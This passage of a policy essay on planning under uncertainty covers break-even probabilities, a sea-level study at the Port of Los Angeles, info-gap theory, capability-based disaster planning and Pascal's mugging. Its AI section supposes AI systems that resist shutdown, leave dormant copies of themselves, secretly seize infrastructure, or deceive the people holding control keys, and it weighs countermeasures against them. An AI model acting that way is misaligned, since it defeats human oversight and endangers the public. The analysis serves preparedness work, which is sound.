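Once analysts know where a plan fails, they can ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan. If protection costs C and would avoid a loss L, and the harmful scenario has probability p, protection is worth buying on average when

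p × L > C

The break-even probability is therefore C / L. For $50 million of protection against a $5 billion loss it is

$50 million / $5 billion = 1 per cent

The break-even probability of 1 per cent covers the whole time the protection lasts. For a wall that lasts fifty years, that is about 1 in 5,000 a year. If the wall would prevent only half the loss, it doubles to 2 per cent over the wall's life.

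People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on which side of 1 per cent it falls. An engineer who thinks the flood has a 3 per cent chance and one who thinks it has a 20 per cent chance should both vote for the wall. If their estimates are 0.1 and 10 per cent, research on the flood's probability could change the decision.

Break-even probabilities also help when an engineer has split a dam failure into twenty variants, each too unlikely to meet a cut-off. Suppose an evacuation plan costs $10,000 a year and would avoid a $5 billion loss whichever gate jammed. Its break-even probability is 1 in 500,000 a year. Because the same plan works for all twenty variants, the planner compares this with the chance of any dam failure, which is higher, at 1 in 100,000. Splitting the failure only causes a problem if the planner calculates a separate break-even probability for each variant using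 the full cost of the plan.

### The Port of Los Angeles

The Port of Los Angeles had to decide whether to protect its facilities against extreme sea-level rise. Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) studied four of these facilities in *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) published a journal version under the same title.

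The main example was the underside of a container terminal, where high-voltage cables run 2.8 metres above mean sea level. The terminals had not flooded in recent decades. Hardening one, for example by raising it and moving the cables, would cost far less during a major upgrade than at any other time. If the port left the terminal as it was and floods became too frequent, the port would have to rebuild early and lose the structure's remaining value.

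The researchers treated ordinary sea-level rise as well enough understood to have a probability distribution. They gave five other quantities only a range:

- how fast the sea might rise if the ice sheets changed abruptly (up to 30 millimetres a year);
- when that faster rise might start;
- how widely hourly sea levels would swing around the yearly average;
- how long the terminal would last (30 to 100 years);
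- how much flooding the port would tolerate (a yearly chance of 5 to 50 per cent).

They drew 500 combinations, spread evenly over these ranges, and for each one averaged the savings over 700 versions of ordinary sea-level rise. Hardening at 1 per cent of the cost of the upgrade paid for itself in 173 of the 500 combinations. In a few, it saved up to twenty times its cost.

Most of the cases where hardening paid off met three conditions identified through scenario discovery. Abrupt sea-level rise had to be early and fast, the terminal had to last more than fifty years, and hourly sea levels had to vary at least 3 per cent more than they do now. Hardening paid off in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions (96 per cent). Those 109 were 63 per cent of the 173 cases where it paid off.

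The break-even probability for this combination was 7 per cent. Two sets of sea-level projections gave the first condition a probability of 14 to 16 per cent. For the combination to reach 7 per cent, the other two conditions would each need a probability of at least about 67 per cent. But the port had never kept a terminal for fifty years, and a 3 per cent increase in the swings was at the high end of the evidence. The researchers concluded that the port could reasonably decide not to harden the terminal.

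They repeated the analysis for the other three facilities, assuming a different hardening cost for each.

| Facility | Height above mean sea level | Assumed cost, as share of upgrade | Break-even probability | Estimated probability of the sea-level condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal top | 3.7 m | 0.1% | 11% | 14–16% |
| Terminal underside | 2.8 m | 1% | 7% | 14–16% |
| Berths 206–209 | 2.3 m | 5% | 10% | 13–16% |
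| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 1.9 m | 25% | 14% | 34–35% |

The researchers set these costs low enough for the port to consider paying them, so the break-even probabilities don't show which facility is most at risk. The port itself estimated the cost of hardening at about 25 per cent of the upgrade cost for all four facilities. At that price, only hardening the crossing deserved serious consideration. Hardening would have to become 5 times cheaper for the berths, 25 times cheaper for the terminal underside and 250 times cheaper for the top.

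Robust decision-making gave the port the same advice about the terminal underside as a conventional probabilistic analysis did, but the port also learned which assumptions that advice depended on.

Some of those assumptions are questionable. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of the three conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. If fast sea-level rise had a 15 per cent chance and the other two conditions 50 per cent each, multiplying would give 3.75 per cent, well below the 7 per cent needed. But if the warming that destabilised the ice also made storms worse, so that wider swings always came with fast sea-level rise, the combined chance would be 7.5 per cent and the advice would change. The 5 per cent discount rate also matters, since it reduces a saving fifty years away to about 8 per cent of its value.

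### The stopping rule this yields

The port study suggests a stopping rule under which a scenario deserves preparation only if it would change which plan is best and informed people could believe it is at least as likely as its break-even probability.

This rule excludes many cases. The asteroid fails the first part because no wall would help. The combination of conditions at the terminal passes the first part but probably fails the second.

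The rule would also have kept the Fukushima tsunami in the plan. Even at 2 per cent in thirty years, the low reading of the government panel's estimate, protection that prevented the accident would have been worth buying if it cost less than a fiftieth of the loss. TEPCO's doubts would not have removed the tsunami, because the rule requires only that informed people could accept the figure, and the panel did accept it.

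An ensemble might have helped with Covid-19 as well. If British officials had varied the type of disease and its rate of spread separately, a computer would have produced the combination that their two scenarios missed, even if nobody had thought of it. But it would not have tested the policy they also missed, stopping the infections, unless someone had put that on the list of actions.

The rule depends on probabilities. In the RAND book, Lempert and colleagues describe their approach as consistent with Bayesian theory but "inverting Bayesian practice", because people judge likelihoods at the end, when only a few still matter. Sriver and colleagues say that their 500 cases do not indicate which futures are more likely, but their 7 per cent threshold also relies on probabilities, because they calculated it by giving equal weight to the cases within each group. They acknowledge that the true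 threshold would be higher if the cases with the largest savings were less likely than the rest.

### Who decides how wide the ensemble is?

In the example of the town and its walls, the planner who minimises the largest regret builds the high wall. If the ensemble leaves out the two-metre surge, the low wall's largest regret falls to $50 million, and the same planner builds that one instead. Deciding whether a two-metre surge is possible therefore in effect determines which wall the planner builds.

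Lempert and colleagues concede that an unconstrained ensemble would include every future anyone could represent and support no useful argument. They count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, which is close to what Betz calls modal falsificationism. Since refuting a scenario is hard, they also use judgement. One of their example constraints is that average economic growth this century is "unlikely to exceed four percent", which is a statement about probability. For the final test of the safety valve, they began with 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because the populations in them looked implausible.

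Analysts can also remove a future after they have seen the results. The RAND researchers expected that people might reject the safety valve's worst case out of hand and delete it. Deleting it might be sensible, because the leaders in it behave so strangely, but the same step would let a plan's supporters delete any future in which the plan does badly. Supporters of a rival plan can instead add an unrealistically good option to the list of actions, which increases the regret of every other plan.

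The port study used a better method, making each range wide enough to include the point at which the decision changed. For the hourly swings, this meant going beyond one published estimate for the California coast, which allowed for an increase of at most about 3 per cent. No case could have met the third condition if the range had stopped at that estimate.

A wide ensemble does less harm if planners follow it with a break-even test. The high wall costs $150 million more than the low one and avoids $600 million of damage in a two-metre surge, so it is worth the extra money only if the surge has at least a 25 per cent chance. A planner who thinks the chance is closer to 5 per cent can keep the surge in the ensemble and still build the low wall.

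No choice of ranges helps if the model leaves out the mechanism. The Castle Bravo team would presumably have sampled only the yields they expected, and an economist in 1950 would have left the ozone layer out of the model.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method for testing plans that doesn't require an outer limit on the scenarios. The planner starts from a best estimate and asks, as Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* puts it, how wrong the data and models can be while the plan "will still yield an adequate result". If the best estimate of the largest surge is 1 metre, a wall that holds up to 1.6 metres can tolerate an error of 0.6 metres. The planner prefers the plan that tolerates the largest error.

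The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap decision theory for years. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he argues that the method is only a simple case of max-min, and that it can't deal with the severe uncertainty for which its supporters recommend it because it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. In *second opinion*, he says that info-gap turns a wild guess into a supposedly robust decision, and calls it "voodoo decision theory".

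An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a wall holds against surges up to 1.6 metres, while a flood gate holds against every surge up to 4 metres except those between 1.2 and 1.4 metres, which make it vibrate and fail. If the estimated surge is 1 metre, the gate tolerates an error of only 0.2 metres and the wall tolerates 0.6, so an info-gap planner prefers the wall. Over an ensemble of surges spread evenly from 0 to 4 metres, the gate works in 95 per cent of cases and the wall in 40 per cent. The wall is probably the right choice if the estimate is good, because the surge will be close to 1 metre. If the estimate is a guess, the planner has no reason to give surges near it so much weight.

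Ben-Haim (2015) responds to the charges about local uncertainty and max-min in a list of frequently asked questions. A defender can fairly say that the planner never has to name a worst case, which max-min usually requires. But preferring a plan because it works near the estimate makes sense only if the truth is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it, which is a judgement of probability. Sniedovich's argument therefore seems stronger under deep uncertainty.

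Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes a paper by a third party, Sprenger, who warned that the result is likely to depend on how the planner measures distance from the estimate. Sprenger also doubted that the method suits systems such as the climate, where small changes can have disproportionate effects. The dispute was still going in January 2022, when Sniedovich posted *Review 2-2022*, about a chapter Ben-Haim had published three years earlier.

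### What happens as the loss grows?

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss rises. For the same $50 million of protection:

| Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $500 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $50 trillion | 1 in 1 million |

Informed people can often say with some confidence that a scenario has less than a 1 in 100 chance. Very few can say that its chance is below 1 in a million, particularly if it has never happened. Once the loss is large enough, almost any scenario that passes the first part of the rule will also pass the second, so enormous stakes need a separate answer.

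The calculation also covers only one precaution at a time. A thousand precautions at $50 million each might all pass, and together they would cost $50 billion. That is one reason to look for preparations that work in many scenarios.

### Applications to AI policy

Writers on AI policy have begun to recommend these methods, but there seem to be no published studies yet that run policies over a large ensemble of AI futures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision-making for choosing what governments should prepare. It says that governments need little new beyond a broad and representative set of AI scenarios. That may be enough to list useful preparations, but to calculate regret, analysts also need a model of how each policy would turn out in each future. The Los Angeles researchers had two centuries of sea-level records and a formula for flooding.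 Nobody has a comparable model of how, say, a licensing rule would change the chance of an AI-assisted attack.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. It also proposes observable triggers for changing course, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or that automate more than half of AI research. Such triggers suit the RAND approach, in which robust plans usually adapt as information arrives. But there still needs to be evidence that the plan a government would switch to performs better.

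The closest thing to a test is a simulation in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. The paper proposes a rule that takes authority away from the system when its behaviour deteriorates and can restore it as the evidence improves. The simulation compared this rule with simpler ones under several artificial operating conditions. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with probabilities instead of leaving them to the end, and the simulation tests a rule for everyday delegation rather than preparations for a catastrophe. Because the rule responds to evidence of deterioration, a harder test would include a system that gave no sign of trouble until it had the authority to do serious damage.

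## Can planners prepare capabilities instead of scenarios?

Evacuation plans, emergency radio networks and stocks of generators are useful in many disasters, so planners can prepare them without deciding which disaster to expect. Capability-based planning applies this idea to a whole budget. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Davis defined it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities suitable for a wide range of challenges "while working within an economic framework", and contrasted it with a "blank-check policy" of preparing for anything that might conceivably arise.

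The economic half of the definition provides the stopping rule. Planners buy the preparations that would do the most good until the money runs out, so they can leave out preparations for a scenario without showing that it is impossible or too unlikely.

A capability that helps in several disasters can also be worth buying when no single disaster justifies it. Suppose a radio network costs $20 million a year and would prevent $5 billion of losses in any of five unrelated disasters, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. It would save an average of $5 million a year for each disaster, or $25 million for all five, which is more than it costs. If it would also help in a sixth disaster that nobody has thought of, it is worth even more.

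### From scenarios to a shopping list

Davis, an analyst at RAND, was writing for the US Defense Department, which for decades had planned its forces around one or two very large wars. Planners assumed that a force able to win those could handle anything smaller. Davis thinks this worked reasonably well against the Soviet Union, which threatened the United States almost everywhere at once. In the 1990s the department planned instead for two wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed both enemies would be stronger than was likely.

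These apparent worst cases included some favorable assumptions. Defenders would have warning while a very large enemy army assembled, and American forces would have well-stocked bases nearby. A force built for such a war might fail against a smaller enemy that attacked suddenly somewhere else. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also blamed reliance on single scenarios more than it blamed planning against particular threats.

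Davis's alternative has four steps:

1. List plausible scenarios by name. His own list has fifteen, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an attack on Latin American drug traffickers.
2. Find the missions that the scenarios require, and keep those that need the leadership's attention. Davis keeps seven, such as halting an invading army quickly. He leaves out control of the air, because the air force will look after that without being told.
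3. Test the existing forces and possible additions against each mission, while varying the warning time, the allies, the weather and the enemy's strategy, to find the gaps.
4. Compare the additions across all the missions and buy those that do the most for the money.

The third step can produce specific requirements. An invading army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day. Defenders who want to stop it within 100 kilometres therefore have 1 to 2.5 days. A headquarters that takes a week to set up is too slow, whichever country is invading.

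For the fourth step, Davis gives an example with invented numbers. The existing force scores 5 out of 10, and he rescores it with each addition. Each new score is an average over two classes of conflict, the management of the forces, and the effect on allies and enemies. The last column of the table shows the improvement divided by the cost.

| Addition | New score | Cost ($ billion) | Improvement per $ billion |
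|---|---|---|---|
| Small guided bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 24 |
| Permanent joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 7.2 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 7.0 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Command and surveillance, package 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Command and surveillance, package 2 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |

A planner with $600 million buys the first three and stops. With $1.2 billion, the planner can add the fighters. (Davis himself divides the whole score by the cost, not the improvement. That gives the same order here, but it would put an almost free item that achieved nothing at the top of the list.)

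The scores depend on how much weight each aim gets. Davis gives the first class of conflict twice the weight of the second, and swapping those two weights moves the brigades ahead of the headquarters. He leaves the weights to senior officials' judgement. Anyone choosing them would surely consider how likely each kind of war is, so this method also seems to rely on rough probabilities.

Davis argues that probabilities can't settle how much of a capability is enough. Some wars are unlikely because the United States is ready to fight them, and a government that cut its army because those wars were unlikely might make them likely. This is a good argument against using today's probability on its own, but a planner could still compare how likely a war would be with the army and without it. The argument also doesn't apply to hurricanes, because preparing for them doesn't make them less likely.

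Davis also doesn't treat the budget as fixed from the start. Planners and politicians decide on needs and funding together, and he says that defence spending tends to follow a broadly shared sense of threat. The stopping point therefore depends partly on how frightened people are, and anyone who can frighten them can move it. A budget ensures that planning stops, but not necessarily at a sensible point.

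His more useful suggestion is to look for circumstances in which a larger capability would help. The Defense Department decided that it needed to be able to drop a brigade by parachute but not a division, largely because it had trouble finding a situation that called for a division. It also considered the high cost of a larger force.

### Demands that every response creates

Davis's method still starts with a list of scenarios, but research on civil disasters suggests that the list matters less than it seems to. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli distinguished the demands of a hazard from the demands of responding to it. A flood requires boats and a radiation leak requires decontamination, but in both, responders have to communicate, find out what has happened, share out people and equipment, and agree on who decides what.

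*Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) draws its evidence for general planning from about four decades of field research. People respond to the same kinds of warning whether the danger is a cyclone or a chemical spill. In many kinds of disaster, the less seriously injured tend to get treated first, and responders fail to make good use of all the available hospitals. Researchers counted 346 organisations at the site of a large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, and coordinating that many would have been hard whatever was burning.

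Quarantelli thinks planners should focus less on the type of hazard than on features such as warning time, speed, duration and the area affected. Earthquakes and explosions have different causes, but neither usually leaves time to evacuate. Planners can cover the main combinations of these features with far fewer cases than they would need to cover every hazard.

He allows for special provisions, such as decontamination, within the general plan. He also warns that a disaster can require different skills from everyday emergencies. Fire crews learn to respond as fast as possible, but doing so at a spill of unidentified chemicals can turn a small accident into a disaster. General training could do harm there unless it taught crews when to wait.

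The argument is weakest for the largest events. Quarantelli's paper mostly sets aside catastrophes, which he considers as different from disasters as disasters are from everyday emergencies. He says that in most disasters organisations keep working about as well as they did before, so responders can rely on them, but he makes no such claim for catastrophes. One of his criteria is also that planning should address what is likely, although in 1994 he interpreted this broadly enough to include new kinds of disaster in computing and biotechnology. His findings therefore give good support to general planning for floods, fires and spills, but much less for the extreme cases that possibilists worry about.

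Clarke recommends assuming that organisations will fail and giving resources to local people beforehand. He would widen the official idea of critical infrastructure to include undertakers, who become essential in a severe flu epidemic, and primary-school teachers, who would have to look after their pupils if a toxic cloud drifted towards the city. Local preparation is often cheap, and it still works when central government can't be reached. But it can't replace things that only a large organisation can produce, such as vaccines.

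### Making the target smaller

Charles Perrow proposed limiting the harm a disaster can do before anyone has to respond. His book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) traces American vulnerability to concentrations of energy, population, and economic and political power, according to a review in American Scientist. "Energy" includes dams and stores of toxic or explosive material. Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, calls the proposal "target reduction" and gives Perrow's example of a ninety-ton railway tank car full of chlorine. Perrow thought releasing the gas could endanger up to seven million people, whether the cause was a tornado, an accident or a bomb. He would put less chlorine in each shipment and keep the trains away from large cities. The government's plan for rail freight proposed only measures such as secure storage yards and fewer unattended tank cars.

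Planners can always imagine a worse scenario, but a railway has a finite number of tank cars, and one of them is the largest. Planners can rank concentrations of hazardous gas by counting the tons of gas and the people nearby, without listing everything that might release it.

Dispersal works best when it brings a disaster within the capacity of the people who have to respond. Suppose a chemical store has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would injure 900 people. The owner replaces it with nine smaller stores in different places, each with the same chance of an accident that would injure 100. Accidents become about nine times as frequent, but the average number of injuries stays at 0.9 a year. If the local hospital can treat 100 people at once, it could treat everyone injured in an accident at a small store, whereas an accident at the large one would leave 800 people untreated.

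Spreading stores out works less well if one event can hit all of them. After the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011) argued that regulators could have greatly reduced the danger, at modest cost, by requiring the operator to spread its reactors out. Separate sites would have made each damaged reactor easier to deal with. However, a tsunami can hit several sites along a coast, and more towns would have had a reactor nearby.

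Dispersal also costs the owners money. Perrow expected the chemical industry to use its campaign donations to block strict rules. Stockton points out that both houses of Congress nevertheless voted in 2007 to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government did. He suspects that presenting the issue as one of national security helped, but says this needs more research.

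### America's fifteen scenarios

After the September 2001 attacks, the United States tried capability-based planning for civil emergencies. The White House's Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security drew up fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were deliberate attacks, including a nuclear bomb in a city, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and a flu pandemic. From these scenarios, officials derived about 1,600 tasks that responders might have to perform, and then 36 target capabilities, such as search and rescue.

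The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the list in 2005. It judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of disaster. This is fairly good evidence for Quarantelli's view, because most of the scenarios that produced the list were attacks. When Hurricane Katrina struck that August, officials already had a hurricane scenario and a list of the right capabilities, but they did not yet have enough of those capabilities.

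In 2011 the government adopted a shorter national list of core capabilities, and from 2012 the states and large cities that received preparedness grants had to assess their own risks. Under this process, called the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, a state:

- chooses the threats that concern it most, considering both likelihood and impact;
- describes how each would affect its people and services;
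- sets a target for each capability;
- compares the target with what it can do now.

If an earthquake would leave 5,000 people needing shelter and the state can house 3,000, it has a gap of 2,000 places. That gap is much easier to budget for than "an earthquake", but its size depends on which earthquake the state chose. Officials who want a good result can choose a smaller earthquake and close the gap without buying any beds, and officials who want a larger grant can choose a bigger one.

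GAO's auditors have criticised the measurement for years. They found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the process, lacked clear and objective measures of capability and relied on states to rate themselves. In 2020 they reported that states tended to give themselves low ratings for recovery, including housing people after a disaster, while most of the grant money went to other capabilities. The process had found gaps, but the money had not consistently followed them. (Some of that spending may have been sensible, because a large gap can be less urgent or more expensive to close than a small one.)

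### Pumps for an unspecified accident

In March 2012, after the tsunami at Fukushima cut off the plant's power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every nuclear power plant in the country to prepare for losing its normal and backup electricity and its usual source of cooling water, at all its reactors at once. The order didn't specify what would cause these losses. An operator has to keep the fuel cool whether a flood, an earthquake or something nobody has considered knocked out the equipment.

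Operators respond first with installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then with portable pumps and generators stored at the plant, and finally with equipment brought from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver equipment within about 24 hours. Each plant also keeps more sets of portable equipment than it has reactors, so that it has a spare.

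Reactor cooling is probably the best example of a capability replacing a list of scenarios. Reactors can fail in many ways, but a large share of the worst accidents involve losing the ability to cool the fuel. Once designers knew that operators had to keep the fuel cool, they could stop listing causes. They could do this because engineers understand very well what a reactor needs, and few planners understand their own systems that well.

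Regulators still needed scenarios to decide how strongly to protect the equipment, since a backup pump is useless if the flood reaches it too. After Fukushima, operators recalculated the floods and earthquakes their plants might face, and some of the new figures exceeded those in the original designs. In 2019 a divided commission issued a permanent rule that required operators to protect the portable equipment only against the original design-basis hazards, and left the new figures to be considered plant by plant. An event much larger than the design basis could therefore disable both the main equipment and its backup. No American plant has yet needed the portable equipment in an accident like Fukushima's, so nobody knows how well it would work in one.

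### Plans that nobody could carry out

Planners can also claim a capability that no organisation has, as they often do in what Clarke calls "fantasy documents". His examples in *Mission Improbable* (1999) include oil companies' plans for cleaning up huge spills at sea and the US government's plans for evacuating cities before a nuclear war. Nobody had successfully done either on anything near the promised scale.

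When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the spill response plan called for equipment to arrive in about five hours. The barge that carried it was out of service and unloaded, so it took more than twice as long. Crews eventually recovered only a small part of the oil. An inspection could have found the problem with the barge, but not the larger problem that the industry had no good way to collect that much oil from open water. Double-hulled tankers are therefore a better investment against this kind of danger than a longer response plan.

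Clarke's objection applies to capability targets as much as to scenarios. A state can write in its plan that it will shelter 5,000 people within a day, and the number looks precise even if nobody has found the buildings. Full-scale exercises help somewhat by revealing missing equipment and keys that don't fit, but nobody can rehearse evacuating a whole region under threat of nuclear attack. Planners should probably give little credit to any capability that nobody has used or tested near the required scale.

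### What would help with AI?

Proposals for AI emergencies increasingly focus on capabilities rather than scenarios. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategies. Chatham House, the British policy institute, recommends modular tools that international organisations could use in different AI crises. For example, it suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

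In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, though they doubt that AI will escape human control in the way many safety researchers fear. They would rather build up society's defences than restrict who may develop AI. They favour some measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and hiring technical experts into government.

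Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, take loss of control much more seriously. They use the term for a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. They too recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. A government can adopt the measures both sides support without first deciding who is right about the danger.

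The table gives a rough judgement of how far some abilities would help in four invented cases.

| Ability | AI-assisted attack on the power grid | Outbreak of a disease designed with AI | Runaway trading by AI systems | AI system that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and emergency contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is time |
| Running food, water and power services by hand | Yes | Partly | A little | Yes |
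| Spare hospital capacity | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Automatic trading halts | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shutting down data centres | Perhaps | No | Partly | Yes, if it has not spread |

Reporting and manual operation help in the most cases, and both would be useful in emergencies unrelated to AI, such as a solar storm that disables power grids. Planners with a limited budget should therefore fund them early. Trading halts help in only one case, but they may still be worth funding because stock exchanges already know how to use them.

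Loss of control also requires more specialised measures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental from adversarial cases. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit-breaker can stop the interaction by separating them. An adversarial system might anticipate the response and leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. Officials would then have to escalate from isolating the system to shutting down data centres, networks and, at the extreme, power supplies.

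At that point a plan could easily become a fantasy document. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could threaten life support for billions of people. No government has shut down and restarted its essential infrastructure on such a scale, let alone at the same time as others. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without agreed thresholds, officials might delay a drastic measure until it was useless, or use it in response to a false alarm.

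Exercises can reveal some of this. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. These can show whether ministers know whom to call and what they are allowed to order. They can't show whether a data centre would shut down when ordered to, so governments would also need technical drills.

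Gruetzemacher argues that stocks of food, medicine and backup power would make a shutdown less harmful, and so make leaders more willing to order one when necessary. He may be right, although less harmful shutdowns would also tempt leaders to order unnecessary ones. The stocks would be useful in many other emergencies, which is a stronger reason to buy them.

Perrow's advice is harder to apply to AI. Spreading AI development among many companies and releasing models openly would avoid relying on a few systems that could all fail together. But an AI system that runs in three data centres is easier to shut down than one anybody can copy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict, classing openly released models among the measures that would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The choice depends on how credible such a system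 is, and planners can't settle that by preparing general capabilities.

No response plan would help if people could not regain control. This could happen if an AI system secretly took control of power, communications and manufacturing, or if an engineered disease killed or disabled nearly everyone who could respond. Gruetzemacher says only measures taken beforehand would help in such cases. He suggests equipment that accepts commands only with a cryptographic key held by people, and ways to shut down power plants by hand. He hopes these measures would make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible.

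These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not break. But a system might persuade or deceive the people who hold the keys, or find a mistake in how engineers built the lock. Some measures, such as manual controls on power plants, would also help against ordinary cyberattacks, which could justify funding them. For measures that help only in the impossible case, a score like Davis's would depend almost entirely on how likely people think that case is.

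## Can tiny chances of enormous harm still dictate the plan?

Because the break-even probability falls as the possible loss rises, a large enough loss can make a precaution look worth taking even though the disaster will almost certainly never happen. Such Pascalian demands are named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that any chance of eternal happiness made belief in God a good bet. Philosophers now usually discuss them through a story about a mugger.

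### The mugger's arithmetic

The story comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In it, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. The number 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

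The number is huge but takes only six characters to write. This matters because one standard way of setting probabilities before seeing evidence makes a hypothesis less likely the longer its shortest description is, with each extra binary digit halving the probability. Adding an arrow lengthens the description slightly, so the probability falls by a small factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system built to follow this calculation would pay, whereas a person would dismiss the threat.

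Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a reward instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. The expected gain is

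1,000 quadrillion × 1/10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days

Pascal can't find a mistake in this, and hands over the wallet.

Bigger threats deserve more doubt, but this solves the problem only if the doubt grows at least as fast as the threat. In the table, a mugger multiplies his threat by 1,000 each time, while his victim becomes only ten times more sceptical.

| Deaths threatened | Probability | Expected deaths |
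|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 |

The least credible threat has the highest expected loss.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tries lowering the probability that the mugger will deliver in proportion to the size of the promise, so that his expected gain never exceeds a millionth of a day. The mugger then brings in his boss, who guarantees that for a promise of x days, another 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same, which makes the expected gain unlimited again. Pascal can choose a formula that lowers the probability faster, but he has to admit that he is choosing it only to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan offer a better reason for doubt: someone with unlimited powers would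 hardly need to rob people. The mugging is therefore evidence against the powers, though it may not be strong enough to outweigh the stakes.

A planner who ranks scenarios by their consequences alone is even easier to exploit than Pascal. Pascal could doubt the mugger, who then had to raise his offer. A planner who never asks how likely a threat is should pay as soon as the mugger threatens one death, since a death is worse than losing five dollars. If two muggers make competing threats, the planner should pay the one who threatens more deaths.

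The max-min rule lets this planner refuse the mugger if the planner also admits that the mugger might take the money and kill everyone anyway. Paying and refusing then have the same worst outcome, so the planner may as well keep the five dollars. But the same reasoning led a max-min planner not to build a sea wall, because an asteroid that no wall could stop was the worst outcome either way.

### Ignoring small probabilities

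The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of this idea. They think it can be rational to ignore a small enough chance whatever is at stake. A regulator who defends a cut-off may be making only the weaker claim that paperwork has to be limited.

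Proposed thresholds vary widely. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The chance that Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise falls below both, but most dangers that governments worry about have probabilities between the two.

Smith argues that any rule for real decisions must allow a margin of error, because people have limited time and can't estimate probabilities precisely. A rule that lets people ignore outcomes with a probability of zero should therefore also let them ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that this new rule would need a margin of error as well. If we may ignore anything below some small probability, we may also ignore anything below twice that probability,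 then three times, and so on until we may ignore everything.

Monton points out that we only live once. Maximising expected value works out well on average over a very long series of choices, but nobody lives long enough to expect a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this is a fair point about a person's own life but a weaker one in ethics, because the state of the world depends on many people's choices, and their unlikely gambles can average out. That seems right for road safety or medical research, but averaging doesn't help with extinction, since nobody would be left to offset the loss with later gains.

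Yoaav Isaacs (2016) objected that Smith's proposal would allow people to run arbitrarily large risks for trivial rewards. He argued that the only way to avoid this is to give up dominance reasoning, which means preferring an option that turns out at least as well as the alternative whatever happens, and sometimes better.

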